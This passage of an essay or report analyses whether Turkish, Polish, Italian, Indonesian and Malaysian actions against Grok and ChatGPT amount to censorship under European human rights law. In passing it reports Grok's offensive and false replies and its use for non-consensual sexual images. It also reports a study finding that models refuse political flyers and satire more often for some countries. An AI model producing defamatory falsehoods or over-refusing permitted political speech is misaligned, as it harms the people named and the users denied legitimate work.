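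The Court of Rome annulled this decision on 18 March 2026 and published its reasons in May. It found that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The reasoning depends on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. When a company handles data across several European countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act for its own residents. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante issued its fine almost nine months later.

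The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the Irish company existed. The court rejected this because a judge would have to examine the alleged violations just to find out which authority had the right to investigate them. It followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. Other European authorities with open cases had already sent their files to Ireland.

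The judgment annulled only the 2024 decision, including the fine and the accompanying campaign. It did not annul order 112 of 2023, and on the court's reasoning the Garante was competent when it issued that order. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, though an appeal may have gone unrecorded.

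The Irish authority is now responsible for any further action on these violations. Critics consider it slow, but it has moved quickly against Grok at least once. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. The case ended in September, ten months before the offensive replies.

### False statements as inaccurate data

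The Italian order affects speech mainly through its third ground. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the Garante applied that rule to ChatGPT's answers. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the result is both a false statement and inaccurate personal data. Although the order is about data, the remedy affects what the chatbot may write about that person. The age-check ground also affects speech, because the Garante was partly concerned about the answers children might read.

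Data authorities have done little to enforce the accuracy rule. PPC Land does not list inaccuracy among the findings behind the fine. Poland's data protection authority opened an investigation after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented biographical details, and the privacy group noyb filed a similar complaint in Austria in 2024. By March 2026, neither authority had published a final decision, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

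A European deputy minister could still use the rule to challenge a chatbot's claim that a relative had skipped a civil service exam, a claim similar to the one in the Grok posts that a Turkish court blocked. The minister would have to argue that the claim was false, whereas Article 8/A allows a Turkish judge to block such a claim on national security grounds even if it is true.

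## When action against a chatbot is censorship

Yaman Akdeniz called the Turkish order of July 2025 censorship. In January 2026, when the British government acted against sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk accused it of trying to curb free speech. Both were right if censorship means any state restriction on content, but that definition also covers bans on child abuse images, so calling a restriction censorship would not show that it is wrong. Under a narrower and more useful definition, a state censors when it suppresses content because of its message, without adequate justification or review.

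By this definition, xAI was not censoring Grok when it deleted posts by its own chatbot, but a government that forced it to delete them might have been. A court has good reason to suppress content when it removes a proven libel.

### The European human rights test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Türkiye, Poland and Italy, helps to settle what counts as adequate. If a state interferes with someone's freedom to give or receive information, it has to show that the measure had:

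- **A basis in law.** People must be able to foresee how the law applies, and it must limit officials' discretion.
- **A legitimate aim.** Article 10 lists the permitted aims, including national security, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the protection of other people's reputation or rights.
- **Necessity in a democratic society.** The measure must be proportionate to its aim.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test to Türkiye's Internet Law before. In 2009 a court in Denizli blocked all of Google Sites, a free hosting service, to block one website for insulting the memory of Atatürk. Ahmet Yıldırım lost access to his personal academic website, which had nothing to do with the case. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court found a violation because the law did not authorise such a wide block and the Turkish judges had not considered a narrower one.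 It held that material could be blocked before a final judgment only with tight control over the scope of the block and effective judicial review.

In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered a block on all of YouTube from 2008 to 2010 over ten videos. Turkish courts had refused to hear three law academics, including Akdeniz, because the order was not addressed to them. The European Court accepted their complaint because they actively used YouTube in their work. It had earlier rejected complaints from readers of a banned newspaper and a user of blocked music sites. A researcher who regularly questions the Grok account would therefore have a better chance of challenging a block than someone who only reads its replies.

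In March 2015, between the two judgments, Türkiye added Article 8/A to the Internet Law, which expressly allowed blocks on whole websites for the first time. Requiring a legal basis is a weak safeguard on its own, because a parliament can pass a law to provide one.

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) on proportionality. Şorli had shared two Facebook posts about President Erdoğan. One was a cartoon of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who wore a dress, and the other wished that Erdoğan's "blood-fuelled power" would be buried, according to Voorhoof's *European Court of Human Rights: Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2022). Şorli spent about two months in detention before trial and received a suspended prison sentence. The Court accepted that Türkiye had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, but found the punishment disproportionate. It also objected to the special insult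 law, which protects the president more than other people, and said Türkiye should change it.

### Whose speech is it?

Krzysztof Gawkowski, the Polish minister who complained about Grok, offered an argument that would make this test unnecessary. Freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", Gawkowski said in the radio interview that Wlodarczak-Semczuk reported in *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*. As an answer to the charge of censorship, the argument would run:

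1. Free speech belongs to humans.
2. A chatbot is not human.
3. Restricting a chatbot therefore violates no one's free speech.

The conclusion follows only if a restriction takes nothing from anyone except the chatbot. A government that bans a dead novelist's book takes nothing from the novelist, but it keeps the book from readers. Article 10 protects the public's right to receive information, and most people who tag Grok want information or a fact-check.

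Users who prompt Grok may also be expressing themselves. Someone who asks it for a rude limerick about a minister is doing much the same as someone who commissions a cartoon. A user who asks a neutral question has a weaker claim to be expressing themselves, because they did not choose the message.

xAI has an interest as well. Article 10 protects companies, so "free speech belongs to humans" is too narrow as a statement of European law. xAI writes Grok's instructions and publishes its replies, and its decision to let Grok be politically incorrect was an editorial choice. Its claim to the worst replies of July 2025 is much weaker, since it apologised for them and blamed a fault.

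Gawkowski could instead make the more modest claim that restricting a machine's output needs less justification than restricting a person's. Blocking a chatbot's reply doesn't send anyone to prison, and anyone who agrees with it can still post the same opinion. A chatbot can also produce abuse for everyone who asks, which gives the state a stronger reason to act. Gawkowski made a similar point about "a higher level of hate speech, which is driven by algorithms".

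This version is persuasive about obscenities aimed at Donald Tusk, because readers lose no information when they are removed. It is much less persuasive about replies that report facts, especially if courts have also blocked the original news reports. The simple version is too broad, because it would excuse every Turkish order against Grok, whatever the posts said.

### From blocking posts to blocking subjects

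Stopping chatbots from answering on particular subjects would go further than Türkiye's blocks on posts. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer quoted by Stockholm Center for Freedom, warns that it could amount to preventive censorship and restrict access to information too broadly. Çayır argues that AI answers are now part of how public information circulates, because chatbots compile what is already online.

If a court blocks a Grok reply, the next person who asks the same question can get a new one. To suppress a story, a court would therefore have to keep issuing orders or make xAI stop Grok from discussing it. A ban on the subject would block accurate replies as well as false ones, before any judge had seen them.

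It is uncertain whether Turkish courts will go that far. The September 2025 order against the whole Grok account would have covered every future reply, but X did not apply it. No known Turkish order requires xAI to keep Grok off a subject, and courts were still blocking individual posts in August 2026. But a secret arrangement would be hard to detect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal.

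Acting in advance is not always censorship. The DSA expects platforms to reduce risks before harm occurs, and a rule that stops Grok from undressing real people in photographs suppresses very little of value. Çayır's warning is much more convincing when a ban covers a subject such as a minister's finances, because most of what it would stop is lawful. The warning would apply equally if the European Commission pressed X to stop Grok from discussing Tusk.

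### Evidence that states influence chatbots' answers

States may also influence chatbots without ordering anything. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about five places, including Türkiye, that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, and 14% of requests about five that do not. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against Erdoğan, while Gemini 3 Pro fulfilled all five. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyer or limerick requests.

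The Board could not determine the cause. Restrictive laws may affect the models through training data or developers' choices, but they cannot be the only cause, because Taiwan, which the Board classed as permissive, had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), gives stronger evidence that state-written text in training data can change a model's answers. The researchers found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training dataset closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained a small open model on additional scripted news. After 6,400 examples, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models also portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of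 countries with more state control of the media, though this result is only a correlation.

Neither study tested Grok in Turkish. The Oversight Board used English prompts and a generic system prompt, so its result does not describe the Grok account on X. Waight and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude for their comparison between countries.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that Grok's account has discussed Turkish censorship freely. In an exchange reproduced by Migliarini and colleagues, a user asked why X had restricted the accounts of two people in Türkiye. Grok replied that X complied with Turkish law to avoid bans and that this suited "Erdogan's censorship goals". Grok is a poor source on X's motives, but the reply shows that it criticised both X and Erdoğan at least once.

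### Hard cases

A judge could block an obscene reply about President Erdoğan's late mother without censoring anyone, provided the judge applied the same standard as for any other citizen and explained why the block was necessary. Protecting reputation is a legitimate aim, and blocking a post is far milder than Şorli's punishment. The July 2025 order instead relied on national security and public order, and İFÖD found that it did not apply the Constitutional Court's test. The order therefore meets the definition of censorship, although a properly reasoned order against some of the same posts might not.

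Ceren Sözeri, a media scholar also quoted by Stockholm Center for Freedom, argues that restricting information about officials makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. This argument is harder to apply to Grok because it can garble the corruption reports it summarises. If it accuses the wrong official, that person has good reason to demand a correction, and a court can examine whether the claim is false. But when Turkish courts blocked the posts (12 by a later count), they cited national security, which allows them to block a claim without deciding whether it is true. These blocks are the clearest case of censorship among the three countries' actions.

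Suppose Grok generates a false claim that a named schoolteacher was convicted of theft. An order to remove such a claim about a private person is not censorship if someone has checked the facts and xAI can contest the order. Removing one reply will not stop Grok from repeating the claim, but blocking every answer that contains the teacher's name would also suppress true statements and could affect other people with the same name. An order against repeating the specific claim would be narrower, but it would work only if xAI could make Grok follow it reliably.

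Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026). Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported that the communications ministry acted because people were using Grok to make fake pornographic images of real people without their consent. Malaysia blocked Grok the next day. Its communications regulator, the MCMC, cited obscene and "grossly offensive" images as well as non-consensual ones, according to Fortune (2026).

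The MCMC had already sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. It found that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address the risks in Grok's design, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). The regulator called its block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until X had effective safeguards.

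Malaysia lifted the block on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. Indonesia kept Grok under supervision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

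The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) that the dispute over Grok's sexualised deepfakes was entirely about public safety and personal freedoms. That is right about the non-consensual images, which harm identifiable people and contain no information the public needs. The argument is less clearly right for "grossly offensive" images, because that category could include political satire.

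Both countries also blocked Grok entirely, so people lost its text answers along with its image tools. Neither country is bound by the European Convention, but the objection to the Google Sites block applies here too, because a restriction on image generation would have been narrower. Malaysia's earlier notices and the short duration of both blocks count in the governments' favour. The blocks were probably wider than necessary, although their aim was not censorship, at least with regard to non-consensual images.

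### The Turkish, Polish and Italian actions compared

| | Türkiye, July 2025 | Türkiye, September 2025 | Poland, July 2025 | Italy, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 Grok posts | The whole Grok account, including future replies | The risks of Grok's design and operation on X | OpenAI's processing of personal data through ChatGPT |
| Legal ground | Article 8/A: national security and public order | National security and public order | DSA | GDPR |
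| Decision-maker | An Ankara criminal judgeship of peace | An unidentified Turkish court | The European Commission, after Poland's complaint | The Garante's president, then its board |
| Effect on users | Lost access to the listed posts | None, because X did not apply the order | None from the complaint itself | Lost ChatGPT for about four weeks |
| Route of appeal | Another criminal judgeship of peace | Another criminal judgeship of peace, if the usual rules applied | No decision to appeal yet; X could challenge one in the EU courts | The Italian courts |
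| Result | X deleted some posts and withheld the rest in Türkiye | Still unenforced in August 2026 | Commission case opened in January 2026, still undecided | OpenAI made changes and ChatGPT returned; a court later annulled a separate fine |

Under the definition of censorship, the reason for each action matters most. The Turkish courts acted against Grok because of what it had posted. Italy's order was mainly about how OpenAI collected and used data, although one of its grounds was the inaccuracy of what ChatGPT wrote about people. Poland also objected to Grok's replies, but it asked for an investigation of the system that produced them.

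The cases also differ in how well decisions were reviewed. Türkiye is the only one of the three where a judge made the initial decision, but appeals there seldom succeed, and the effect of a successful one may not last. Korkut reports that the journalist Diren Yurtsever regained access to a blocked X account in February 2026, but a new block followed in June. Italy's Garante also issued its order before hearing from the company, but it soon reconsidered.

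The number of people affected is a poor guide to whether an action is censorship. Italy's order restricted users' access far more than the Turkish block on 50 posts. The Italian order still needed justification under Article 10, because the European Court treats any measure that blocks access to online information as an interference, whatever its legal basis. The Garante may have acted too hastily, but a disproportionate data protection order is censorship only if the authority uses it to suppress what a chatbot says.

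Poland's complaint did not restrict anything. But if Gawkowski had carried out the threat to block all of X, Poland would have cut off access to millions of lawful posts because of one account's replies. The Denizli court did something similar when it blocked all of Google Sites because of one website.
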